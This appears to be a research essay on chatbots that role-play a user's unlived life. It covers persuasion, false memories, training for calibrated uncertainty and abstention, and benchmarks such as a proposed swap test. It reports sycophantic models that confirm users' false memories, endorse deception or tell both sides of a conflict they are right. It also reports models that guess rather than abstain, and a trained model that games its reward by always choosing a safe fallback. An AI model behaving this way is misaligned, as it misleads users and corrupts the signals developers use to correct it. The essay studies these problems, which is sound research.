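Making a problem feel close changed people's opinions much more in the experiment on satellite security than in the one on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had firmer views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In the first experiment, the effect came almost entirely from people who knew little about the subject. The accountant probably knows little about how professional cellists live, so an invented cellist could be quite persuasive.

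People who disliked AI were influenced about as much as those who liked it. The number of AI suggestions they accepted made no difference either, and participants accepted only about 17% of them overall. People who felt more in control of the story held much the same policy views as those who felt less in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor indicator of how far a story has influenced them.

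Early testers objected when the AI gave them emotions they didn't have, for example by adding one after they typed "I was". Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore told it to continue the story without describing what the user thought or felt. In the finished experiments, the AI mostly added places and objects, while the participants wrote the worry and panic themselves. The AI still made mistakes about people's lives, and in one story it added a phone call to an aunt who had died.

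A chatbot that plays the accountant's other self can hardly avoid describing feelings, because the accountant will ask about them. If it says "I was terrified before every concert," it attributes an emotion to someone who is supposed to be the accountant. It could at least ask how the accountant used to feel before playing in public, and base the line on the answer.

### False memories and beliefs about another life

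A vivid simulation could also affect what people believe about their actual past. *Imagination inflation* (Garry, Manning and Loftus, 1996) named the effect in which imagining a childhood event makes people more confident that it happened. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* (Dudek and Polczyk, 2025) describes the procedure. People rated how likely it was that each of 40 events had happened to them as children. Two weeks later, they imagined four of the events they had rated as unlikely. The researchers then pretended to have lost the first ratings and asked for new ones.

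Imagining a childhood event can make people more confident that it happened, but the effect is usually small. Brewin and Andrews (2016), in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, report that in Garry and colleagues' experiment, confidence rose for 34% of the imagined events and 25% of the others. In 13 of the 14 sets of average ratings they reviewed, imagining an event added no more than about one point on a seven- or eight-point scale, and people on average still thought the event unlikely. Only a minority of participants changed their ratings, and it is more accurate to say they became less certain that the event hadn't happened than that they came to believe it had.

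Conversation can have a stronger effect, at least when a chatbot confirms people's mistakes. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of a shop robbery. Some then answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One question was about a security camera outside the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

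People answered these questions on an online form, to a chatbot with a fixed script, or to a chatbot that used a language model. The researchers told the language model to agree with each answer and reinforce it. If someone said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot confirmed the answer, added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail. A control group received no misleading questions. The table gives the share of the five false details that people later remembered as true.

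| Group | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot told to agree | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The gap between the last group and the control group narrowed over the week because the control group's memories got worse. But people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was. A chatbot with better instructions might have done much less damage, but an ordinary sycophantic chatbot may agree with users' mistakes without anyone telling it to.

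The accountant is unlikely to remember a concert in Vienna that never took place, because they know they spent those years doing tax returns. Brewin and Andrews separate three things that people often group together as "memory": believing that an event happened, having images of it, and trusting that the images are accurate. The accountant could have a vivid image of the concert without believing that it happened.

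False memories are a greater risk for events *before* the branch point, because the accountant and the cellist share that part of their lives. Suppose the chatbot has the cellist say, "Do you remember how Mrs Novak cried when we told her we'd got in?" The accountant did have a teacher called Mrs Novak and told her about the place. The accountant may agree that she cried, the chatbot may add that she had never had such a gifted pupil, and a week later the accountant may remember both. A chatbot playing the other self should therefore use only the shared past that the user has described, and ask if it needs more.

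If the accountant comes to think, "I would have been a soloist," they have formed a belief about a counterfactual, not a memory. None of the experiments on imagination inflation tested such beliefs. Imagining the soloist's career might make it seem more likely, just as imagining a childhood accident makes the accident seem more likely, but this is a guess. The belief would also be harder to correct than a false memory of the robbers' car, which a recording can disprove, because no recording exists of the accountant's career as a musician.

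The two kinds of error can reinforce each other. *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs*, a philosophical paper, points out that people who mistake something imagined for a real experience are prone to form other false beliefs that fit it. An accountant who falsely remembers Mrs Novak calling them her most gifted pupil has an apparent reason to think they would have been a soloist.

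### How freely a chatbot should play the part

The accountant is an adult who asked for a character, and there is a good case for providing one. People read novels and play role-playing games without supervision. If both sides understand that the cellist is invented, the cellist's lines are performative assertions and don't deceive anyone. Fiction can also help people reconsider their own stories, as it may have done for the visitors to the house with three windows. There is also little evidence of harm. None of these experiments tested an alternative past, imagination inflation is usually weak, and people felt less anxious after talking to their future selves.

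But agreeing to hear a story isn't the same as agreeing to let it change a decision. The people who switched options in the avatar trial had consented to the simulation and uploaded their own photographs and voices for it, so they almost certainly knew the avatar wasn't real, but it still influenced them.

The company behind a character may also have its own interests. Poonsiriwong and colleagues imagine a careers app that partners with certain employers and makes the future selves who work for them especially vivid. They worry that users would struggle to notice this influence because it comes from a character with their own face and voice. A conservatoire that sells courses to adults could do the same to the accountant. Adults can reasonably choose to hear a cloned voice, but the safer default is to leave it out, especially since people in the trial cared more about what the avatars said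 than how they looked.

Labels help, but one may not be enough. Dudek and Polczyk describe an earlier experiment in which Stefanie Sharman and colleagues gave people cues for telling imagined childhood events from real ones. One cue made the imagined scenes feel less like old memories, and the other gave people a different explanation for why the events seemed familiar. Neither cue prevented imagination inflation alone, but the two together did. These cues weren't labels on a story, so the comparison is loose, but it seems sensible for the chatbot to say before the conversation that the cellist is invented, and to say so again afterwards, when the accountant is deciding what to make of it.

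Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend showing users several selves by default. This makes it harder to steer everyone towards one life, but the group that met two selves still changed their minds far more often than the control group. When the selves come from an alternative past, showing several could make matters worse, because two happy cellists may make accountancy look sadder than one would. The versions should therefore differ in how well things went. One cellist might play in an orchestra, another might teach, and a third might have given up at 25 and retrained as an accountant.

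Each version also needs some ordinary setbacks. Unbecome's rule that every ending has gains and losses is a good default, but a chatbot shouldn't apply it to everyone. A user who imagines leaving a violent partner ten years earlier doesn't need the AI to invent a benefit of having stayed.

The chatbot could begin like this:

> I'll play a version of you who went to the conservatoire. I'm making this person up, so nothing they say is evidence of what you missed, and I could just as easily write one who gave up after a year. What were you like at 19, and what did you love about playing? You can say "stop" whenever you'd like to talk to me instead.

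The accountant replies that they loved quartets and hated performing alone. The chatbot can then answer as the cellist, without adding a disclaimer to every line:

> I never got used to playing alone, so I stopped trying. I teach eight-year-olds during the week, and my quartet gets about two bookings a month, mostly weddings. I had three years in an orchestra before it ran out of money. My shoulder has been bad all winter. But last Sunday we played Schubert to eleven people in a cold church, and I was happy. What did you do on Sunday?

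The orchestra, the shoulder and the eleven people are invented, but the dislike of playing alone came from the accountant. The cellist mentions being happy, because an account with only setbacks would be as slanted as one with only triumphs. The last question brings the accountant's actual life into the conversation.

Suppose the accountant doesn't answer it, and asks, "Should I quit my job and audition again?" If the cellist says yes, the advice will seem to come from someone who has tried it, although nobody has. The chatbot should leave the role even if the accountant hasn't said "stop":

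> I'll answer this as myself. I invented the cellist, so their life isn't evidence about whether you should leave your job. Were you already thinking about leaving before we started, or did the story make it sound appealing?

If the accountant had been thinking about it for months, the chatbot can help them find out what working cellists earn and whether a conservatoire would take someone of 34. It could also suggest playing in an amateur quartet before they resign. A real cellist could tell them more about the profession than an invented one, and might know a quartet that needs a player.

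## Training a model to state how unsure it is

When a chatbot tells the accountant that the invented cellist's life isn't evidence, it gives a less satisfying answer than a confident one. Ordinary training mostly discourages this, because developers test models with questions on which a lucky guess scores better than an honest "I don't know", and train them on ratings from people, who tend to prefer replies that agree with them.

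### Why guessing pays

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that this stage would produce some false statements even if every sentence in the text were true. The clearest cases are facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model will probably get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The text never describes the life a user didn't live, but it describes many similar lives, so a model can easily write a plausible version.

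Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point if it guesses a birthday at random, and no chance if it abstains.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a shorter account of the same research, compares two of the company's older models on a test of factual questions:

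| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini is wrong almost three times as often. Kalai and colleagues would instead tell the model how sure it must be before it answers, and set the penalty to match. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point. With the answers in the table, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 26 = −4 points per 100 questions, and o4-mini would score 24 − 75 = −51. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so if a model is 80% sure, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, and abstaining is better.

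This still leaves out some good replies. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model can also express uncertainty by hedging, omitting a doubtful detail or asking a question. The 40-year-old who wonders about moving abroad hasn't said where they would have gone, so the most useful reply may be to ask.

### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses instead of abstaining on the questions it fails to answer correctly. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

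Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first has a rate of 59%, so it answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and abstains on 16. The second has a rate of 4%, so it answers about two wrongly and abstains on 38. More than a quarter of the first model's answers are wrong, and the user can't tell which ones.

A model that never answered would score 0%, so a low rate doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate (1%) on one ranking by Artificial Analysis.

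Developers can change the rate quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for its predecessor. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models have since become worse on this measure, because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the questions in October.

All of these questions have known answers, and none concern lives that a user might have lived. A model that abstains when it doesn't know a date might therefore still describe, with complete confidence, the flat in Lisbon where a user would have lived.

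### Why agreement pays

Developers also train chatbots on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The chatbot then writes many replies, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with the highest predicted ratings more likely. If people choose flattering replies, the chatbot learns to produce them.

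OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Participants who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again, so training on their ratings would have made the AI more sycophantic.

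In another 2025 study, *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues gave models both sides of the same moral conflict in separate conversations. In 48% of cases, the models told each side that it was not in the wrong. A chatbot could similarly blame Chris for the unhappy marriage when talking to the nurse who turned down Robin, and blame the nurse when talking to Chris. Anthropic found sycophancy in a quarter of relationship conversations, which suggests that the problem also occurs outside experiments.

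### A score that rewards honest odds

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the chance they actually believe. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published a well-known one in 1950. Its score is the squared difference between the stated chance and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

Suppose a user dropped out of university after a year and asks whether they would have finished their degree if they had stayed. Of comparable people who stayed, 60% finished. If a model says 90%, its penalty is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 for someone who finishes and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 for someone who doesn't. The expected penalty is:

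0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33

If it says 60%, the two penalties are 0.16 and 0.36, and the expected penalty is:

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24

No other answer has an expected penalty below 0.24. If the true chance is *p* and the model's answer is *q*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The model's answer doesn't affect the first term, and the second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

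The squaring is essential because a model penalized by the plain distance between its forecast and the outcome would learn to exaggerate its confidence. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a forecast of 60% would receive an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while a forecast of 100% would receive only 0.40.

The Brier score also rewards a model for distinguishing between people with different chances. Suppose half of these students have a 90% chance of finishing and the other half have a 30% chance. A model that predicts 60% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but its average penalty is 0.24. A model that predicts 90% for the first group and 30% for the second has average penalties of 0.09 and 0.21, or 0.15 overall. The Fragile Families Challenge suggests that models often can't identify such groups, in which case predicting 60% for everyone scores better than guessing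 who belongs to which.

### Building the score into training

An early method made the model's prose useful to someone who has to make forecasts. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, a small model by today's standards, in two steps:

1. The model wrote several passages on the same subject. Another model merged them into one, using the level of agreement between them to add phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of". The first model then learned to imitate these merged passages.
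2. The model wrote new passages, and a simulated reader used them to estimate the chances of various answers to related questions. A proper scoring rule compared the estimates with the correct answers, and the model earned more reward when its passage led the reader to better estimates.

The trained model was better calibrated than models trained only to be factual, and about as accurate. The reader's forecasts determine the reward, so a passage full of vague warnings gets a low one. But the method requires many questions with known answers, and a simulated reader may not react to "fairly likely" as a person would.

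Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had the model give an answer and a confidence *q*, and put the Brier score directly into the reward:

reward = correct − (correct − *q*)²

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model that says 60% gets an average reward of 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, while one that says 90% gets 0.6 − 0.33 = 0.27. A model that accurately states its chance *p* of being right gets *p*² on average, so its reward still rises when it finds an answer more likely to be right. Damani and colleagues report better calibration with no loss of accuracy, even on kinds of question that were not in the training. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers, made calibration worse.

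The model still answers every question, however unsure it is. A developer who wants it to abstain has to choose a confidence cutoff afterwards, such as 70%, and hide every answer below it.

### Learning when not to answer

A chatbot should also be able to say why it isn't answering. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes questions that have no single answer, because they are ambiguous or leave something out, from questions that the model can't answer by itself. "Who would I have become in Lisbon?" is the first kind. "What share of emigrants to Portugal leave within five years?" has an answer, which a chatbot can look up if it doesn't know.

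Ren and colleagues tested 18 models, most of them now a year or more old, and many confused questions that have no definite answer with questions they couldn't answer themselves. On questions that required knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 out of 100 at recognising the first kind but 29 at recognising the second. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, which works through a problem at length before it answers, solved slightly more maths problems than the ordinary version. But it scored 0 at recognising when a problem was beyond its ability, compared with 84.8 for the ordinary version. Ren and colleagues suspect that training on hard problems leads models to treat a question as unanswerable when they fail to answer it. A chatbot with this fault might tell the 40-year-old that nobody can know how many emigrants return, when it hasn't checked.

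Sometimes a model detects that a question is unanswerable and answers it anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five small reasoning models maths problems with missing or faulty information. Some responses repeated the same reasoning until they reached the length limit. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning and asked for an answer, the models correctly abstained at some point in more than half of these cases.

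Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models needed at most about a quarter of their written reasoning to identify what was missing from an underspecified task. They therefore penalised reasoning that continued past that point. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models remained about as good at answerable questions as before.

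In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to abstain without telling it which problems were too hard. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and "I don't know" scores *c*, a value in between. If *c* is 0.4, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 40%.

With standard training methods, this reward often failed. A model that gets 20% of its answers right early in training earns 0.2 on average by answering and 0.4 by abstaining, so it learns to abstain. Once it abstains on everything, it produces no right answers to learn from. In a maze task with a safe square as the fallback, the unmodified standard method ended up always choosing that square when *c* was 0.3 or more, and almost never choosing it when *c* was 0.1.

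Arora and colleagues changed what the training maximises to:

(1 − *c*) × log(chance of success) + *c* × log(1 − chance of error)

The logarithm of a number close to zero is a very large negative number, so a model that never succeeds scores extremely badly, however safe it is. This gives more weight to rare successes. Suppose *c* is 0.4 and 16 attempts at a problem produce one right answer, 11 abstentions and four errors. The right answer gets a weight of 0.6/1 + 0.4/12, or about 0.63, and each abstention gets 0.4/12, or about 0.03. The right answer therefore counts 19 times as much as an abstention, compared with 2.5 times under the simple reward.

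Researchers trained one model at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On problems from the AIME, a difficult American maths competition, the most cautious instruction reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, with the model abstaining on more than 70% of the problems. Right answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. The model had been right at most 20.9% of the time, so it lost at least a seventh of its right answers.

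Rewarding a model for caution can improve its performance. In the game Minesweeper, a model that earned half a point for stopping safely won 77.4% of its games, compared with 67.4% for one that earned nothing for stopping. The more cautious model also hit mines much less often.

The maths models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot. The cautious instructions also increased abstention on unanswerable questions from AbstentionBench, which covers subjects such as history and medicine, so the effect isn't limited to maths. But Arora and colleagues point out that the right fallback differs between tasks and can be hard to specify. When a user asks about an unlived life, saying "I don't know" is better than inventing a spouse but worse than giving a rough range or asking a good question.

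### Practising on lives that people did live

Each of these rewards depends on someone knowing the right answer, or at least knowing that there isn't one. Nobody knows whether "you would have become an architect" is right. None of the studies offers a way round this, but a developer could train the model on what happened to other people after a similar choice. Long-running surveys and government registers contain many such choices, and training could use them as follows:

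1. Take a real person's record and cut it off at a branch point, such as the month when they chose between two universities.
2. Show the model everything before the cut, along with the option the person chose.
3. Ask for the chances of specific later events, such as finishing the degree, living abroad at 30 or working as an architect at 40.
4. Compare these with the rest of the record, and use the Brier score as the reward.
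5. Test the model on people whose records it has never seen.

This would discourage the vivid stories that chatbots easily write. Suppose 5% of people with a certain record become architects. A model that assigns a 90% chance to that outcome gets an expected penalty of 0.77, while one that assigns 5% gets 0.0475. The model could still use information about the world after the cut, such as the financial crisis of 2008, because those events would have affected the unlived life too.

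Scoring the probabilities a model states would also supply the calibrated measure of uncertainty that LifeSentence lacks. The model would learn from many small predictions with known results how often lives with a given start and choice turn out a certain way.

The model would learn from them only how people's actual choices turned out. Suppose 200 young musicians with identical records were offered places at a conservatoire. Of the 100 who accepted, 30 make a living from music at 34. The other 100 refused, many of them because, like the accountant, they hated performing alone. If those 100 had gone, only ten would have made a living from music. The model learns to give a probability of 30%, which is right for those who accepted but three times too high for those who refused. Training would never correct this error, because no record shows how the second group would have done as musicians.

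Lotteries and waiting lists provide a partial check. For the Moving to Opportunity experiment, a developer could show the model the early records of children whose families didn't win a voucher and ask how they would have fared with a voucher. The model's average prediction should match the average for the children whose families did win. But this tests only the average, so a good model would still give a range for any one person. There are also few such lotteries, and none for marriages.

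Cutting the record off at each choice also keeps the model from learning to use later events, such as the engineer's career after Michigan, as clues to the person's hidden traits. Adding the later years wouldn't solve this, because no record shows both a person's career after Michigan and the same person's career after Penn.

The records are also private. People who answered questions about their jobs and marriages for a survey in 1990 didn't agree to help train a chatbot, so a developer should ask for their consent or use data from people who have already agreed to this use.

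### Wording that doesn't steer

A chatbot can push someone towards a conclusion even with well-calibrated odds. The chance that the engineer would have reached the top 1% from Penn was between 5% and 17%. If the engineer regrets choosing Michigan, a chatbot could say, "As many as one in six people like you would have made it." If they want reassurance, it could say, "At least 83% would have missed it anyway." Both statements follow from the same range, but each leaves out the part that the user would rather not hear.

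*Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., Anthropic, 2022) describes how to train a model on written principles. The model drafts a reply, criticises it against a principle, and rewrites it. It then learns from the rewritten replies. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of replies and chooses the one that follows the principles better, and these choices serve as the reward.

For questions about unlived lives, one principle could require the model to give both the chance that something would have happened and the chance that it wouldn't have. Another could forbid naming a feeling that the user hasn't mentioned, which would rule out telling the nurse that "part of you has always known it". A third could forbid choosing a comparison group to get the answer the user seems to want.

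Principles like these leave room for interpretation, so the developer would also need paired examples. One pair could set "as many as one in six" against this reply:

> If you'd gone to Penn, you'd have had a 5% to 17% chance of reaching the top 1%, so an 83% to 95% chance of still missing it.

Training should favor the second reply, both here and when the user hopes for reassurance and the alternative is "at least 83%". If the examples always come in pairs where users hope for opposite answers, the model can't succeed by learning that Penn is good or that regret is bad. It has to learn that the user's hopes shouldn't change the odds it gives or which side of them it mentions.

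If ordinary users choose the winning reply, they will probably often choose the slanted one, since Cheng's participants preferred the sycophantic replies. A model that applies the principles may do better, but it has also been trained on human preferences, and it can judge only the text of a reply, not its effect on the reader.

This training could also produce a chatbot that gives only empty answers. If it penalizes slanted replies but never useless ones, the chatbot could avoid penalties by answering every question with "Every path has its ups and downs," much like the maze model that always went to the safe square. The Brier score only partly prevents this. When the true chance is 60%, saying 50% raises the expected penalty only from 0.24 to 0.25. When the true chance is 95%, saying 50% raises it from 0.0475 to 0.25, so the score mainly penalizes vagueness about things that are nearly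 certain.

A model that can choose its own predictions could avoid even that penalty by making only trivial ones, such as a 99.9% chance that the user would have eaten breakfast in Lisbon. The developer should therefore choose the questions, as Band and colleagues did for their simulated reader. In some of the paired examples, the losing reply should also be an empty hedge. For instance, "Nobody can say how your life would have been different" could lose to "You'd almost certainly have made different friends in your twenties, and if you'd stayed ten years you'd very probably speak Portuguese."

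## Testing answers that cannot be checked against the facts

A developer who has trained a chatbot to give the odds both for and against an outcome needs to test whether the training worked. Nobody can look up how an unlived life would have gone, so the test has to examine something else, such as the reasoning in the answer, whether the answer changes with the user's hopes, or how it affects readers.

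### What-if questions about the world

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests models' reasoning with WhatIfBench, a benchmark of 220 open-ended questions that have no single right answer, such as what would have happened if American women had flown in combat in the Second World War. Models reply in ordinary prose, and an AI judge, GPT-5.4, gives each reply a process score and a rubric score.

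For the process score, GPT-5.4 turns the reply into a causal graph. It splits the text into short claims and draws an arrow wherever the reply connects one claim to another. It then checks whether the reply explicitly supports each arrow that stands for a causal link.

process score = supported causal links ÷ all causal links

A reply with no causal links scores 0.

For the rubric score, the judge marks the reply from 1 to 10 on each of several criteria that the researchers wrote for that question. The criteria cover matters such as keeping to the premise, explaining the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. With *n* criteria:

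rubric score = sum of the marks ÷ (10 × *n*)

One reply about the women pilots got marks of 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5, for a rubric score of 25 out of 50, or 0.50. It got the 3 because it never explained what earlier change would have led the armed forces to accept women. The final score is the average of the process and rubric scores. If the judge had accepted 14 of 20 causal links in that reply, its process score would be 0.70 and its final score 0.60.

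| Model | Process | Rubric | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94% | 63.31% | 64.62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39% | 54.82% | 59.11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43% | 52.24% | 56.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78% | 54.50% | 55.12% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07% | 46.45% | 52.26% |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07% | 49.92% | 51.99% |

The most common fault in weak replies was naming a plausible consequence without explaining how it would come about. The same six models all scored between 89% and 93% on IfQA, an older test whose what-if questions have short, known answers. Qwen3-Max came first on IfQA but fifth on WhatIfBench, so success on questions with known answers is a poor guide to success on open-ended ones.

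The best current score may be well above 64.62%, because Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-5.6, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. GPT-5.6 replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

A causal link can pass without being true, because the judge checks only whether the reply states it clearly. Suppose a chatbot tells the accountant who gave up the cello, "You would have joined an orchestra, which would have taken you to Vienna, where you would have married a violist." Each link is explicit, so it could pass even though there is no evidence for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the process score measures how coherent an explanation is, not whether it is correct.

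The rubric penalises overconfident speculation, but not very heavily. The judge can give an average mark of up to 8 to a reply that speculates without qualification, but no more than 6 to one that gives conclusions without mechanisms. In principle, the Vienna story could score 1 for process and 0.8 on the rubric, or 90% overall. A reply that gave the accountant only well-founded probabilities, with no causal links, would score 0 for process and at most 0.6 on the rubric, or at most 30% overall.

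This makes more sense for the questions in WhatIfBench, where people want the explanation. Those questions concern science, technology, history and society, and the researchers rejected any that depended on private information. A model could therefore do very well on them and still invent personal details, such as a spouse for the accountant.

### Answered or abstained

A developer could instead test whether a chatbot declines to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 sets of questions, each with some that a model should answer and some that it shouldn't. In one example, a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't say what the dog weighs. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, and extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Models often expressed doubt in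 their reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

Newer models still often fail to abstain on some kinds of question. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 on six of the sets. When nobody knew the answer, the models abstained between 83% and 100% of the time. When the answer might have changed since their training, Claude abstained 73% of the time, GPT-5.2 36% and Gemini 20%. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models still tend to abstain less well than ordinary versions of the same models.

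*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of models that control robots, may be closer to the question about moving abroad. It reports that models abstained in 41.3% of cases when an instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, but in only 2.6% when the instruction could have meant any of several objects. "If I had moved abroad" could also mean several things, and a chatbot may simply pick one.

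All of these results depend on a yes-or-no label, which works poorly for questions about unlived lives because it can't separate helpful replies from useless ones, or harmless stories from misleading ones. Kirichenko and colleagues count both "I don't know" and a detailed reply that answers only part of the question as abstentions. The engineer's sample reply, which begins "Nobody can tell you what you would have earned" and then gives useful figures, would probably count as an abstention, and so would an empty hedge. The Vienna story would count as an answer whether the chatbot presented it as fact or as fiction.

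Kirichenko and colleagues left out a group of counterfactual questions because it was unclear whether a model should abstain or speculate and answer creatively. Pan and colleagues point out that abstention outside tests is "rarely binary", since a model can ask for more context or give a partial answer. Arora and colleagues note that the abstention label doesn't distinguish a question that has no answer from one that is too hard for the model.

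*Abstain-R1* (2026) describes training a small model to follow a refusal with a clarification. A test for questions about unlived lives would need to score the clarification as well as the refusal, because the clarification is often the only part of the reply the user can use.

### Tests based on the developers' rules

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turns developers' published rules into tests. One model reads a rule and writes prompts for situations in which it would apply. A second model replies to them, and a third judges whether each reply follows the rule. For example, a prompt testing OpenAI's rule that a model should be "rationally optimistic" could come from a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement.

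The researchers used 20 prompts for each of 118 rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and tested 16 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's 64% of the time. The paper gives GPT-4.1's compliance with OpenAI's rules as 79% in one place and 74% in another. In its own tests, OpenAI found compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

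A developer could use this method to test whether a chatbot follows the rule against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The first model could write the nurse's question about Robin in a dozen moods, and the judge could check whether the chatbot assumes that the nurse wants reassurance.

SpecEval tests one rule at a time, though, and questions about unlived lives often bring two rules into conflict, such as honesty and concern for the user's wellbeing. Ahmed and colleagues leave such conflicts for future work.

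The rules may also contradict each other. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) presents a method for finding contradictions in the text without testing any model's behaviour. It also points out that outsiders don't know which edition of the rules a developer used to train a given model. A chatbot that breaks the current edition may be following an older one.

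### A swap test

A chatbot could do well on all three benchmarks and still tell every user that they chose well. A swap test could detect this. The test is only a proposal, and it borrows from the experiment in which Cheng and colleagues gave models both sides of the same conflict.

Two hypothetical versions of the engineer each got into both Penn and Michigan in 2006, with the same grades, plans and worries, and each tossed a coin to decide. One went to Penn and the other to Michigan. In separate conversations, each asks how likely someone like them was to reach the top 1% of earners at 33 after attending each university. Neither says how their career has gone.

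The test uses a coin because people's reasons for choosing a university can be evidence about their prospects, as with Dale and Krueger's students, and that could justify different odds. Both users keep their careers secret because someone who reports missing the top 1% gives the chatbot information that the other user hasn't. With these precautions, the chatbot has the same information about both users' prospects, so it should give them the same odds.

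Suppose it gives these instead:

| Reply to | Chance from Penn | Chance from Michigan | Penn's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Penn graduate | 18% | 8% | +10 points |
| The Michigan graduate | 10% | 12% | −2 points |

The swap score is the difference between the two advantages:

10 − (−2) = 12 points

A chatbot that treats both users alike scores 0. A positive score means it favours whichever university the user attended, and a negative score means it favours the one they turned down.

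The average of the two advantages is 4 points, close to the 4.6 points in the waiting-list study. A test based only on averages would therefore rate this chatbot as quite accurate, although it misled both users. To see which way each reply leans, the developer could add a third conversation, in which a friend describes the engineer without saying which university they chose. If the chatbot tells the friend 15% for Penn and 10% for Michigan, the Penn graduate's reply leans towards Penn by 5 points and the Michigan graduate's leans away from it by 7.

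A low swap score isn't enough, because a chatbot that gives everyone 50% for both universities also scores 0. Where good figures exist, the developer should also check accuracy, for example with the Brier score. The developer should also repeat each conversation, since a chatbot may give slightly different odds each time.

Some users hope to hear that they made a mistake, so the developer should run the test again with two graduates who both say they have always regretted their choice. A sycophantic chatbot might then score −12 instead of 12. The developer should report the two results separately, because their average would be 0.

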